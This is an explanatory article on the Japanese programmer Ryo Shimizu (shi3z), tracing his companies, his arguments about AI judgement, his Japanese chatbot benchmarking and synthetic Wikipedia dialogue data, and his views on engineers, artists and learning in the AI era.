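# Ryo Shimizu (shi3z) on large language models, AGI and the singularity

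## Who is Ryo Shimizu, and what did Shimizu think AI was for before ChatGPT?

Ryo Shimizu (清水亮), who writes online as shi3z, is a Japanese programmer, company founder and author who has explained artificial intelligence to Japanese readers since the mid-2010s. Shimizu has also sold AI, first at the software company Ubiquitous Entertainment (UEI) and then at Ghelia (ギリア), a joint venture with a Sony research laboratory. In the years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Shimizu repeatedly returned to the idea of using AI to judge a situation and work out what to do next.

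### From Dwango to Ghelia

Shimizu was born in Nagaoka in 1976 and started university in 1994. According to *Shimizu Ryō*, a short biography on the Japanese news site Nippon.com, Shimizu worked on the operating system for Microsoft's next game console while a student at the University of Electro-Communications. Shimizu joined the internet company Dwango in 1998, later became vice-president of its North American arm, and founded UEI in 2003. In 2005, Japan's Information-technology Promotion Agency named Shimizu a "genius programmer/super creator", a title that profiles often quote.

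TechWave published an interviewer's notes on an early podcast with Shimizu, undated but from the first years of the iPhone. In the notes, Shimizu describes the first six months at Dwango as the model for UEI. Dwango paid 300,000 yen and asked for nothing in particular, and Shimizu built more than thirty prototypes, including a fast web server and networked games. UEI was meant to let Shimizu keep working that way forever. Shimizu also thought that car navigation was the nearest thing to AI at the time, and that similar software with access to a person's diary could suggest what to do next, such as eating now or stopping at a shop that has a book the person wanted.

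Shimizu had run UEI largely by instinct, which stopped working once direct reports passed 20 and the company reached about 130 people. So Shimizu decided to build something purely for its own sake, hoping that contract work might follow. The result, in 2013, was enchantMOON, a tablet that takes handwritten commands and that led to Ghelia. The Bridge, which covers Asian start-ups, reported a price of 39,800 yen and more than 1,000 pre-orders within an hour. The film director Shinji Higuchi and the critic Hiroki Azuma helped design the tablet.

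Several companies got in touch, including Sony Computer Science Laboratories (Sony CSL). Sony CSL's *Spin Out from Cybernetic Intelligence* traces Ghelia's technology to the Delta Project, which the laboratory and UEI began in 2014. The project produced software for reading handwriting, recognising images and searching technical documents. Its first-year budget was so small that Shimizu asked for at least a hundred times as much for the second year, and got it. UEI, Sony CSL and the investment firm WiL founded Ghelia on 30 June 2017, but Sony CSL didn't announce it until late November.

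In that announcement, Sony CSL and its partners argued that only rich companies with engineers could use AI, and said Ghelia would target everybody else. Its first product, GHELIA Studio, would require no programming. A user would upload data, see which kinds of AI it could train, and pick one, and training would start automatically. Shimizu planned to step down as president of UEI to concentrate on Ghelia. In October 2026, DeveloperZine described him as Ghelia's founder in *教養とは、トークンを減らす技術である。清水亮氏が語るAI時代のエンジニアの資質*, an interview on what engineers need in the age of AI.

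Shimizu's large output is spread across a long-running blog called *shi3z's diary*, posts on the publishing platform note, columns, an X account and YouTube videos. For the years before ChatGPT, the edited material is the easiest to consult and check, though much of it comes from people with something to sell. It consists of one book, one Nippon.com article, a couple of interviews and the announcements of Shimizu's companies.

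### Four terms

Deep learning means training artificial neural networks with many layers on data. Programmers used to decide which features of a picture, such as ear shape, should count as evidence of a cat. A deep network learns its own features from examples, and most of the progress in AI since the early 2010s has relied on this method.

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that has learned to predict text one token at a time. A token is a unit of text, often part of a word. Learning to predict text enables the model to answer questions, write and program. ChatGPT runs on an LLM.

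Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Definitions vary, so a forecast for AGI means little until the forecaster has picked one.

The singularity is a supposed point at which AI improves itself so fast that people can no longer foresee what follows. The preface to a 2017 deep learning textbook from Kodansha Scientific mentioned the popular date of 2045, but its writer did not believe the story and cautioned that deep learning still worked only on a limited range of problems.

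### The campaign for deep learning

In 2016 and 2017 Shimizu mainly argued in public that Japan should take deep learning seriously. In October 2016 KADOKAWA published Shimizu's *よくわかる人工知能* (*Yoku Wakaru Jinkō Chinō*, "Understanding AI"), a 327-page book for general readers. The first chapter covers the state of AI and why deep learning is revolutionary, and includes a conversation with Yutaka Matsuo, then an associate professor at the University of Tokyo. The second chapter is about how deep learning will affect business. KADOKAWA promoted the book for its access to researchers at Toyota, at the University of Tokyo and in supercomputer development, and for its look ahead to 2025. The emphasis on business is typical of Shimizu, who was running a company at the time.

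Nippon.com lists a single article by Shimizu, dated 12 April 2017. It is almost certainly *Deep Learning's Rise Leaves Japan Playing AI Catchup*, which first appeared in Japanese two weeks earlier. The article sorts AI into generations. The first goes back to Alan Turing and includes early neural networks. The second covers signal and information processing, the field in which the article places more than 90% of AI researchers. The third is deep learning. This history is rough. It credits the second generation with the World Wide Web, which few people would call AI. It also dates the start of Japanese work on thinking machines to the mid-1980s, but Kunihiko Fukushima, at the broadcaster NHK, had already published the neocognitron, an ancestor of today's image-recognition networks, in 1980.

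The article is sharper as a complaint about institutions. Japan's economy ministry had asked Shimizu to help plan two sessions on deep learning for the June 2016 meeting of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence. When the planners discussed titles, one academic joked that nobody would come to a session with "deep learning" in its name. Shimizu complains in the article that hardly any Japanese university had a dedicated researcher in the field, and that many of the professors steering the new programmes were "little better than novices". These are Shimizu's impressions, with no counts to support them, and Shimizu's company was in the deep learning business.

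The best evidence in the article comes from machine translation. Japanese researchers had put most of their effort into analysing the structure of language, believing they had to understand intelligence logically before they could rebuild it. In November 2016 Google switched to a neural network that learned from a huge number of example translations without any such analysis, and the quality jumped. Shimizu concluded that the older approach might be a dead end.

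### Why Go counted for more than cats

Shimizu made the fullest case for AI in business to 鷲尾 (Washio), in the interview *あらゆる産業がAI化する時代を、僕らが作る* ("We will build the age when every industry turns to AI"). It is undated but mentions money that Ghelia raised in October 2020. Globis Capital Partners, which had invested in Ghelia, published the interview, and one of the firm's staff takes part in it. It is therefore a good source for what Shimizu argued but a weak one for how well Ghelia's products worked.

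Shimizu said that a program that wins at the board game Go astonishes researchers at AI conferences around the world more than anything else, and far more than one that can tell dogs from cats. To win, the program has to analyse the position, judge it and form a strategy. Previously only people could do that, so people made every final decision, in business and elsewhere. He argued that a machine with the same ability could read a profit-and-loss account and a balance sheet and make a management decision, and that with enough data to learn from, it would judge more accurately than a person.

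Ghelia had done the same in October 2018, when it announced a partnership with the American company Cogitai. It argued that the public knew about image recognition and language analysis but had not yet noticed reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. Ghelia proposed using reinforcement learning to automate work that had needed human judgement, in fields such as finance and construction.

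The Go program that everybody had in mind was AlphaGo, from Google's DeepMind, which beat the leading professional Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. It had two deep networks. A policy network proposed moves, and a value network estimated who was winning. DeepMind first trained the policy network to imitate the records of human games. It then set versions of that network to play one another and used the results to improve the play and to train the value network. (The Nippon.com article has the policy and value networks playing each other, which is a slip.)

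The first half of Shimizu's argument is sound. Estimating who is ahead in a Go position that nobody has ever seen is judgement in an ordinary sense of the word, and the game was hard enough that researchers had not expected a program to beat the top professionals until about 2025.

The step from games to running a business is much shakier. In slides published by the Foreign Press Center Japan (2016), Matsuo explained that a program learned to play video games after its designers made the score its reward. It began with bad moves and slowly found clever ones. A company has no such score, so someone has to decide whether this year's profit matters more than surviving the next ten years, and that choice is a large part of what managers do. Managers also can't see everything the way Go players can, because a balance sheet doesn't show a rival's plans or that an engineer is about to quit.

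A Go program can also practise in a way that an AI managing a company cannot. AlphaGo could play itself as often as DeepMind liked, but nobody can run the same company a million times, and a firm only sees the result of the choice it made, never of the one it turned down. Shimizu passes over this difference by changing the method halfway through the argument. The Go program surpassed its human teachers by playing, while the AI that reads company accounts is supposed to learn from "large amounts of data", which means past records. A network trained on those records might well be better than a banker at predicting which firms will fail, which would be useful. But deciding what a failing firm should do next is a different problem, and a network trained only on what managers did in the past will tend to repeat it.

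The rules can also change during the game. In the same interview, Shimizu gave the example of Ghelia, which had planned to launch a consumer product early the following year, but the pandemic disrupted the schedule.

AI may be able to run a company, but a win at Go is poor evidence that it can. The analogy works better for small decisions that a business makes thousands of times and whose results it can count, such as how much stock to order. Matsuo's slides include an intermediate case from 2015, in which robots at Berkeley learned to assemble a toy plane by trial and error. The robots worked in the physical world, but success was easy to recognise and a failed attempt had almost no consequences.

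### What Ghelia built for Try

Ghelia's best-documented project was for Try Group, a large Japanese tutoring company. In the interview, Makoto Saito, Ghelia's co-founder and chief operating officer, describes the system, and Shimizu explains why it made commercial sense.

Takarada (2022), a Try executive, explains in *Try Group's ICT Education Strategy amid Education Reforms* that tutoring schools gave new students a paper test of 200 or more questions, which took two hours or longer. A teacher at the local branch then used the results to decide where the student was weak, so the diagnosis depended on the teacher. Ghelia's replacement takes about ten minutes.

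The two companies announced their alliance in August 2019, in Try Group's *家庭教師のトライ、ソニーCSL出資のギリア株式会社と資本業務提携* (2019). Most educational AI at the time started from a question the student got wrong and worked backwards through earlier topics. That suits mathematics, where each topic builds on the last, and students who already know the basics. Try wanted a system that also covered English, Japanese, science and social studies, for students at any level. It chose to estimate a student's whole profile from a small number of answers.

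To do that, someone first has to collect complete profiles. Try Group describes the method only in outline, but says it requires students of every ability who have answered every question in every unit. With enough complete answer sheets, a program can learn which answers tend to go together, and then fill in most of a new student's sheet from a few replies. Saito told Washio that the idea for the system came early but the existing records were too thin to build it, so tens of thousands of students sat tests that Try wrote for the purpose. The plan had been for about 70,000 students across all 47 prefectures. Saito said that because algorithms are public, the quality of the data decides who wins.

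The finished system rates a student's understanding of each unit from one star to three, and the rating decides what comes next:

| Rating | What it means | What the system recommends |
|---|---|---|
| One star | The basics are missing | Video lessons of 10 to 15 minutes |
| Two stars | The student has the basics but has not mastered them | A summary of the key points, to start with |
| Three stars | The student has mastered the unit | Practice problems |

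A second program, the exam predictor, picks 50 practice questions from more than 60 books based on the student's target university and current level. By September 2021 it covered 824 departments at 129 universities.

Takarada reports that the diagnosis agrees with the full test 80 to 90% of the time and takes a tenth as long. Students who would give up during a two-hour test may well finish a ten-minute one. But Takarada also complains that the long paper tests did not measure understanding accurately, so agreement with a full set of answers is a less impressive standard than it sounds. Try gave the same figure in 2019 for a small preliminary study, before the large trial had begun, and it doesn't measure whether students learned more. Takarada claims that all 32 universities the exam predictor covered in its first year set questions "similar" to the predicted ones, but doesn't say how similar.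 Takarada also lists universities that individual students got into against the odds, but gives no comparison with students who didn't use the predictor.

The Try system is modest compared with the Go argument. Sorting a student's knowledge into three grades is more like telling cats from dogs than planning a game, and a short table then matches each grade to a lesson. Shimizu's point was that the system took over a decision a teacher used to make. But the decision was narrow, and Try could collect the right answers in advance.

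Shimizu judged an AI system by whether it made money for the client, and thought one that didn't was not worth installing. If the system raised marks efficiently, Try could attract new students and perhaps charge higher monthly fees. Shimizu said Ghelia kept working with clients until the AI was profitable, while some competitors stopped after a trial showed that it might help.

The profits from this work were to fund products for the public. Shimizu had two kinds in mind: a free service that anyone could use, like Google, and an expensive tool for fewer people, like Photoshop. Ghelia had been working on the second kind for some time. The GHELIA Studio announcement had promised in 2017 that people with no knowledge of AI could easily use the tool, but Shimizu admitted that this was not yet the case.

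## What does Shimizu say about language models, AGI and the singularity?

Shimizu's best-documented work on language models is practical. Around the end of 2023 he was publishing test scores for Japanese chatbots, and soon afterwards he used an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run) to make training data in Japanese. Dated forecasts from him for AGI or the singularity are much harder to find, as are definitions of either term and considered statements on machine consciousness or regulation.

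### The 2045 problem

Japanese readers learned about the singularity largely through Takuya Matsuda of Kobe University. Dentsu-ho, the advertising company Dentsu's magazine, credits his 2012 book *The 2045 Problem* with starting serious popular discussion of it. In 2015 WIRED Japan held an event inspired by Matsuda's "Singularity Salon". Tickets sold out quickly, so the organisers added a second venue. More than 600 people came, the largest crowd WIRED had drawn in Japan.

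The dates came from the American futurist Ray Kurzweil. *The year 2045, when computers will surpass humankind* (Matsuda, 2014) reported his predictions that AI would become conscious around 2029 and that computers would surpass humankind around 2045, after which history becomes unpredictable. At the WIRED event, Matsuda gave 2029 as the date for AGI, meaning human-level intelligence that can pass the Turing test, in which a judge chats by text and tries to tell the machine from a person. Passing this test is different from becoming conscious, because a program could fool every judge without experiencing anything. There is no accepted test for whether a program has experiences.

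The Turing test part came early. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges chat for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a particular kind of person, judges picked it as the human 73% of the time.

We don't yet know whether human-level AI will arrive by 2029. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reports that Google's leaders signalled in August 2026 that AGI was within reach. Google sells AI, so their view is weak evidence for the 2029 date.

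"Singularity" has also come to mean the moment machines begin accelerating their own evolution. Axios defines it this way and quotes Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google's DeepMind, saying that we are "standing in the foothills of the singularity". Machines could start to speed up AI research well before they surpass humankind, so Hassabis could be right today even if the 2045 prediction is wrong.

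### A prediction about language that held up

Shimizu made one prediction in this area that can be checked. In the April 2017 Nippon.com article, he suggested that analysing the structure of language by hand might be a dead end, because Google's translation had improved so much by learning from examples.

Translation turned out to be a good place to look. Two months later, Google researchers published *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced the transformer, the kind of network behind today's large language models. They first tested it on translating English into German and French. A mechanism called attention lets the network draw on any other word in a passage when it processes each word. The network has no built-in grammar, so it has to learn from the text which words are relevant to each other. OpenAI and others then trained transformers on ordinary text, and the resulting models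 could do other tasks as well as translate.

Shimizu was right about learning from examples, at least for building systems that work. But the method needs a lot of examples, and some languages have far more than others. Meta reported that Japanese made up about 0.1% of the training text for Llama 2, its open-weight model of July 2023, compared with almost 90% for English. Anybody who wanted to turn such a model into a good Japanese chatbot had to train it on more Japanese text.

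### Scoring Japanese chatbots

By the end of 2023 several groups had tried. The model page *shisa 7b v1*, for another developer's Japanese chatbot, compares twelve models on the Japanese version of MT-Bench and credits eight of the scores to shi3z. MT-Bench has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, and a strong language model marks each answer out of ten.

These are the eight scores from Shimizu:

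| Model | Score | How its developers made it |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 8.41 | OpenAI's closed model |
| ELYZA-japanese-Llama-2-7b-fast-instruct | 4.86 | Llama 2 with further training on Japanese |
| ja-stablelm-instruct-gamma-7b | 4.01 | The French model Mistral 7B with further training on Japanese |
| japanese-stablelm-instruct-alpha-7b | 2.74 | Trained from scratch on Japanese and English |
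| Mistral-7B-OpenOrca-ja | 2.23 | A variant of Mistral 7B, with "ja" for Japanese in its name |
| youri-7b-chat | 2.00 | Llama 2 with further training on Japanese |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 1.78 | Mistral's own chat version |
| llm-jp-13b-instruct-full-jaster-dolly-oasst-v1.0 | 1.31 | Trained from scratch by a Japanese research consortium |

The two best models built for Japanese started from a foreign model, which makes sense because a network that has already learned to reason and write in English needs less Japanese text than one trained from scratch. But youri-7b-chat had the same head start as ELYZA's model and scored less than half as much, so the developers' later work also mattered a great deal.

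I wouldn't judge Japanese research by the bottom score, either. The "jaster" in that model's name is a collection of older language tests, many of which require only a word or two in response. A model tuned on those tests learns to give short answers, but fuller answers score higher on MT-Bench.

The *shisa* page says its comparison is not a definitive ranking, because the Japanese test was still under development. Its developers used a version of GPT-4 to mark their own runs, and the 9.40 it gave its own answers was the highest score. Language models tend to favour answers in their own style, so that score may be inflated. But this bias can't explain why gpt-3.5-turbo was more than three points ahead of every Japanese model. Shimizu had complained in 2017 that Japan was neglecting deep learning, and by this measure the country was well behind six years later.

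### Turning Wikipedia into conversations

A network trained only to predict text is as likely to continue a question as to answer it. Developers turn it into a chatbot by training it further on example conversations. These were plentiful in English but scarce in Japanese, so Shimizu set out to create some Japanese ones.

Shimizu made the dataset from a July 2023 copy of Japanese Wikipedia. LLaMA-Pro-8B, a model that researchers at the Chinese company Tencent released in January 2024, rewrote the articles as question-and-answer conversations with several turns. A program then screened the results, with no human check. On the dataset's page at Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, Shimizu reported that seven A100 graphics processors had produced 10,000 conversations in 24 hours. Only about 3,000 were usable, and Shimizu published those first.

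Running seven processors for 24 hours uses 168 processor-hours, or about a minute of processor time per conversation and more than three minutes per usable conversation. At $2 per processor-hour, a plausible rental price at the time, the whole run would have cost about $340. A small company could therefore make a few thousand Japanese conversations in a day for much less than it would pay people to write them.

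The waste is not surprising. Tencent's researchers had made LLaMA-Pro by adding eight new layers to the 32 in the smallest Llama 2 and training only the new ones, mainly on code and mathematics. This training did not improve its Japanese. Llama 2 also has few Japanese tokens, so it often needs several to write one character, which slows it down. ELYZA had added thousands of Japanese tokens to fix this, which is why its model has "fast" in its name.

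Shimizu then scaled the experiment up. He later released *ja_conv_wikipedia_llama2pro8b_10k* on Hugging Face, with 10,900 rows, which would have taken about 36,000 attempts at the first run's success rate. For the largest documented run, he reported on the same site that the same hardware had produced 60,000 conversations in 18 days, and he credited the computing to a machine called Tsuginosuke at a company called FreeAI.

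The figure of 60,000 conversations is ambiguous. The first run generated 10,000 a day and kept about 3,000, while the long run averaged 3,333 a day. Either the machine had slowed to a third of its earlier speed, or the 60,000 are the conversations that survived screening. The second reading fits the numbers better, but Shimizu writes that the team generated 60,000 and then screened them, which supports the first. In that case, if only 30% survived, the long run yielded about 18,000.

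More seriously, Shimizu reported how many conversations the method made but gave no before-and-after score for a model trained on them. The screening may have let through fluent conversations with wrong facts, and Shimizu warned that some might be strange. In principle, a simple test would have been to train one of the weaker models in the table on the new conversations and run MT-Bench again.

Shimizu also told users that they could use the data in commercial services because it came under the Llama 2 licence. But that licence barred people from using the model's output to improve any large language model other than Llama 2 and its derivatives, so a company could use the conversations to improve ELYZA's model but not one based on Mistral. Wikipedia's licence also requires people who adapt its text to credit it and share the result on the same terms.

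### Why the size of the model matters

Llama 2 also came in a version with 70 billion parameters, which would probably have written better Japanese. The obstacle to using it was memory. A processor has to hold all of a model's parameters while it runs, and developers usually store each one in two bytes:

- LLaMA-Pro has about 8.3 billion parameters, so it needs about 17 GB.
- A model with 70 billion parameters needs 140 GB.
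- Storing each of those 70 billion parameters in four bits, which is half a byte, cuts this to 35 GB.

Each A100 in Shimizu's machine had 80 GB of memory, so it could hold its own copy of LLaMA-Pro and process a different batch of articles. The 70-billion-parameter model would have needed two A100s per copy, so seven could have run only three copies, with one left idle. It also does more than eight times as much arithmetic per token as LLaMA-Pro. With the larger model, the one-day run would have taken well over a week.

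Besides its parameters, a model stores in memory the intermediate results for every token so far, so that it doesn't have to recompute them as it writes. For LLaMA-Pro this comes to about 0.66 MB per token, or 2.7 GB for a conversation of 4,096 tokens, the most that Llama 2 can handle. An A100 with 63 GB to spare could therefore work on about 23 conversations of that length at once. A run like Shimizu's is cheap because it processes many conversations at the same time.

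Four-bit quantisation matters most to people with less hardware. It rounds each parameter to one of 16 levels, usually with a separate scale for each small group of parameters. This makes the model slightly worse but reduces it to a quarter of its size at 16 bits. A 70-billion-parameter model still takes 35 GB, which is too much for a 24 GB gaming card but fits in a desktop computer whose graphics processor can use 64 GB of memory. An 8-billion-parameter model takes about 4 GB and runs on an ordinary laptop.

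### From parameters to tokens

Shimizu's 2023 book on generative AI is titled *教養としての生成AI* (*Kyōyō to shite no Seisei AI*). *Kyōyō* means general education or culture, the things an educated person should know. The headline of Shimizu's October 2026 interview with DeveloperZine defines *kyōyō* as a technique for reducing tokens. People who use a model through a company's online service pay by the token, and someone who knows the name of what they want can ask for it with fewer tokens.

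## What does Shimizu think AI leaves for programmers, artists and learners to do?

Shimizu thinks AI leaves engineers the parts of the job that depend on being human. He argued this in October 2026 in a two-part interview with the AI magazine AIdiver, which DeveloperZine shared with its readers. His views on artists and on children learning to program are less clear, because the best evidence is what he built, promoted or published.

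### When the engineer waits for the code

The interview starts with vibe coding, which means making software by describing it to an AI and accepting the code it writes. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, coined the term in February 2025. According to DeveloperZine, about a year and a half later AI had moved past prototypes and could write a clone of a spreadsheet program in 30 minutes. A coding agent does this by running a language model in a loop to write code, run it, read the error messages and try again, while the user mostly waits.

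Shimizu discusses that wait in the second part, *AI時代に求められるエンジニアは「誰かのために何かを思いつける人」* (2026). Writing programs used to be most of an engineer's role, but he thinks it no longer is. In his view, what remains is "being human", meaning psychology, *kyōyō* and ordinary kindness, such as picking up an empty can when nobody is looking. According to the title, the age of AI needs engineers who can come up with something for somebody else.

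The empty can has a practical reading, though it sounds sentimental. A coding agent usually works on what someone has asked for. Nobody asks for the can to be put in the bin, so the person who picks it up has to notice it and care enough to act.

The spreadsheet is a good example, though not one of Shimizu's. Dan Bricklin thought of it in 1978 at Harvard Business School, after watching a lecturer change one number on a blackboard and then rewrite every figure that depended on it. He and Bob Frankston turned the idea into VisiCalc, which went on sale in 1979. Although an agent can now copy the program in half an hour, Bricklin first had to notice the problem it solves.

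The spreadsheet clone also makes programming look easier than it often is. People already know how a spreadsheet should behave, so the request is short and mistakes are easy to spot. And the agent starts from nothing, whereas many engineers mostly change old software that other people depend on.

Still, professionals are moving the same way. Soon after the term "vibe coding" appeared, the programmer Simon Willison argued that it didn't cover all programming with AI. By May 2026, in *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I'd like*, he admitted that vibe coding and agentic engineering had started to converge in his own work, which disturbed him.

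### Culture and the token bill

An example, not Shimizu's own, shows how *kyōyō* can save tokens. Suppose a shop owner asks an agent for a program to keep her accounts. She wants to record every payment twice, once where the money came from and once where it went, so that a mismatch between the two totals reveals a mistake. The agent gives her a list with a running balance. She complains, and it adds a second list that doesn't have to agree with the first. The third version works. If she had heard of double-entry bookkeeping, she could have asked for it by name and probably got it the first time.

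Most of the saving comes from avoiding the failed attempts. If each version of the program takes 3,000 tokens, three versions take 9,000. The model also rereads the earlier code before each new attempt, which adds 3,000 tokens the second time and 6,000 the third. That makes 18,000 tokens where 3,000 would have done. (Reading usually costs less than writing, so the bill grows by less than six times.)

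This kind of saving should shrink as models improve, because a good model would identify double-entry bookkeeping from the shop owner's description. But she at least knew what she wanted. Someone who had never come across the idea would have accepted the running balance. Culture may therefore matter more for knowing what there is to ask for than for asking briefly, which is also closer to Shimizu's point about thinking of something for somebody else.

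Tokens have become a real expense. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company that put no limit on token use. Between July 2025 and April 2026, its monthly spending on the coding agent Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer. The cost per pull request, a proposed code change that colleagues can review before it goes in, rose more than tenfold to roughly $19. Even so, $856 is small next to an engineer's monthly pay, so although a failed attempt wastes both tokens and engineers' time, the company has more reason to save the time.

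### A company that doubled its output

The same company is a good place to test Shimizu's claim that writing code is no longer most of the job. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told the engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests per person within a year. He and his colleagues followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. They compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, then subtracted the change among developers whose AI use had stayed the same.

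The company reached its target in the tenth month. A developer's output rose by only about 12% when they first used AI, then kept growing with use. In the researchers' main estimate, AI multiplied a developer's output by 1.46. This is less than the full doubling because some of the rise happened across the whole company at once.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
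| Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written | Almost none | About 90% |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

The 90% figure strongly supports Shimizu, as does the finding that junior and senior engineers gained about equally from AI. If years of coding practice decided who benefits, the senior engineers should have gained more. Managers gained the most, at about 86%, which the researchers attribute to people who had shipped little code now being able to contribute.

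Output rose by 44% in code collections that the company had started since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. The oldest part of the product dates from 2012, and knowing why someone wrote that code in a certain way may still be worth a lot. But the newer collections also use more modern technology, so age may not fully explain the difference.

At first, people had more code to review, since the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. But the company increasingly gave this work to AI as well, and many of the remaining human reviews were approvals without a comment. Quality did not visibly collapse. The share of changes that undid earlier ones stayed flat, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These measures are coarse, though, and miss faults that nobody has found yet.

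None of this tests what Shimizu says about kindness or culture. Pull requests don't record design, meetings or mentoring, where understanding other people would matter most. Developers made 2.1 times as many changes that added features, but He and colleagues did not measure what the extra code achieved, so we can't tell whether customers wanted it.

Figures for releases and downloads would be better evidence, but they would still be hard to interpret. If programmers wrote far more code but released only a little more software, and downloads did not rise to match, the reason might be that thinking of something people want had become the hard part. Slow testing or a crowded market could also explain the gap.

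To test Shimizu's claim directly, researchers would have to measure how well engineers understand other people, then see whether users choose to use what they make. Employers have a similar problem, because kindness when nobody is looking is hard to spot in a job interview and hard to reward afterwards. It could therefore become more valuable to users without raising engineers' pay.

### Pictures, and the people who draw them

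Shimizu opened an image-generation service called Memeplex in 2022, just as Japanese artists were turning against such tools. It ran on Stable Diffusion, an open-weight model that Stability AI released that August. Developers train such a model by adding noise to captioned pictures and teaching the network to remove it. To make a new picture, the model starts from noise and removes it step by step, guided by the user's words. Training takes a vast number of pictures, and the developers had not asked the artists for permission.

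A week after Stable Diffusion came out, the Japanese company RADIUS5 released a test version of mimic. As Automaton's *New AI image generating service in Japan stirs debate* (2022) explains, artists were supposed to upload their own illustrations, which the service would analyse to generate new ones. Artists protested against the use of their work for AI art. An obvious worry was that users would upload other people's drawings. RADIUS5 suspended the service within days.

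The Korean illustrator Kim Jung Gi died in October 2022. Days later, a former game developer fed his drawings into an AI model and shared the model online as a homage. Nieman Lab's *AI-generated art sparks furious backlash from Japan's anime community* (2022) describes the anger in Japan and quotes a fear that young artists are training for work that will never support them.

Article 30-4 of Japan's Copyright Act lets AI developers copy works for training without permission, provided that the purpose is not to enjoy the expression in those works. In *生成AIをめぐるデータガバナンス*, Watanabe (2025) sets out the argument for this freedom, which is that cheap training data lowers the cost of developing models, encouraging competition, bringing down prices and helping people find uses for AI sooner. But Watanabe warns that the argument depends on debatable assumptions about markets, risks and ethics, and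 that some people whose works are used for training may lose money.

In March 2024, a government subcommittee on copyright tried to clarify the limits in *AIと著作権に関する考え方について*. It cautioned that its views were not legally binding and did not settle the status of any particular system. According to the accompanying summary, *AIと著作権に関する考え方のポイント*, the exception does not cover training that also aims to reproduce the creative expression in the original works, which may include tuning a model on one artist's pictures. A company that knowingly trains on pirated copies is also more likely to be liable.

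On this reading, someone in Japan who tuned a model on Kim's drawings could have faced legal trouble, while the developer of a general image model would be at less risk. This partly answers artists who object to imitation, but it does little for those who fear losing work, because illustrators can lose commissions to a model that doesn't copy any particular picture.

Shimizu's own position on copyright is not well documented, and we can't infer it from his running an image service. He has promoted AI art publicly. In October 2024 the software news site 窓の杜 interviewed him and the president of the computer company Thirdwave about that year's AI Festival. The headline described the festival as a place where opportunities arise, with past prizewinners returning as AI artists or sponsors. The final judging of the third AI Art Grand Prix also took place there.

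Ishii (2026), in *第五回AIアートグランプリ*, reports that a manga by a group called Comical Brothers won the top entertainment prize in the competition's fifth edition. So some artists have found something to do with AI, but a prize for a few people who chose to use it doesn't show how illustrators in general are faring.

Fujita (2026) writes in *生成AIによる創作で「文化」が変わる* that people can now turn their memories, fantasies and the lives they didn't choose into novels, songs and manga, for themselves or a handful of others. Fujita argues that people disputing what happens to jobs are missing this more important change.

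This is awkward for Shimizu's argument, because people who can make what they want have less need of someone to think of it for them. The same could happen with software, since the shop owner who can describe her accounts program doesn't need an engineer to guess what she would like. Shimizu's kind of engineer would still be useful where people have put up with a problem so long that they no longer notice it, as the lecturer at the blackboard perhaps had.

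### Should children still learn to program?

Judging by their titles, Shimizu's 2014 book *教養としてのプログラミング講座* ("A Course in Programming as General Education") treated programming as *kyōyō*, or general education, and his 2023 book treated generative AI the same way. In the 2026 interview, *kyōyō* is part of what an engineer still needs once AI writes the programs. DeveloperZine says the interview's second part also covers how to train people from now on, but it is about engineers and business staff, not children, so no direct comparison is possible.

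The argument about tokens is a reason to teach children some programming anyway. A child who knows what a loop or a database is can ask an agent for one, and is more likely to notice when the agent has built the wrong thing. Shimizu and his colleagues cite research showing that it still takes experienced developers to evaluate and debug what AI writes, and that relying on AI for long periods can erode those skills. They also found that junior and senior engineers gained about equally, but even the juniors were professional programmers, so this doesn't show that a child can skip the basics.
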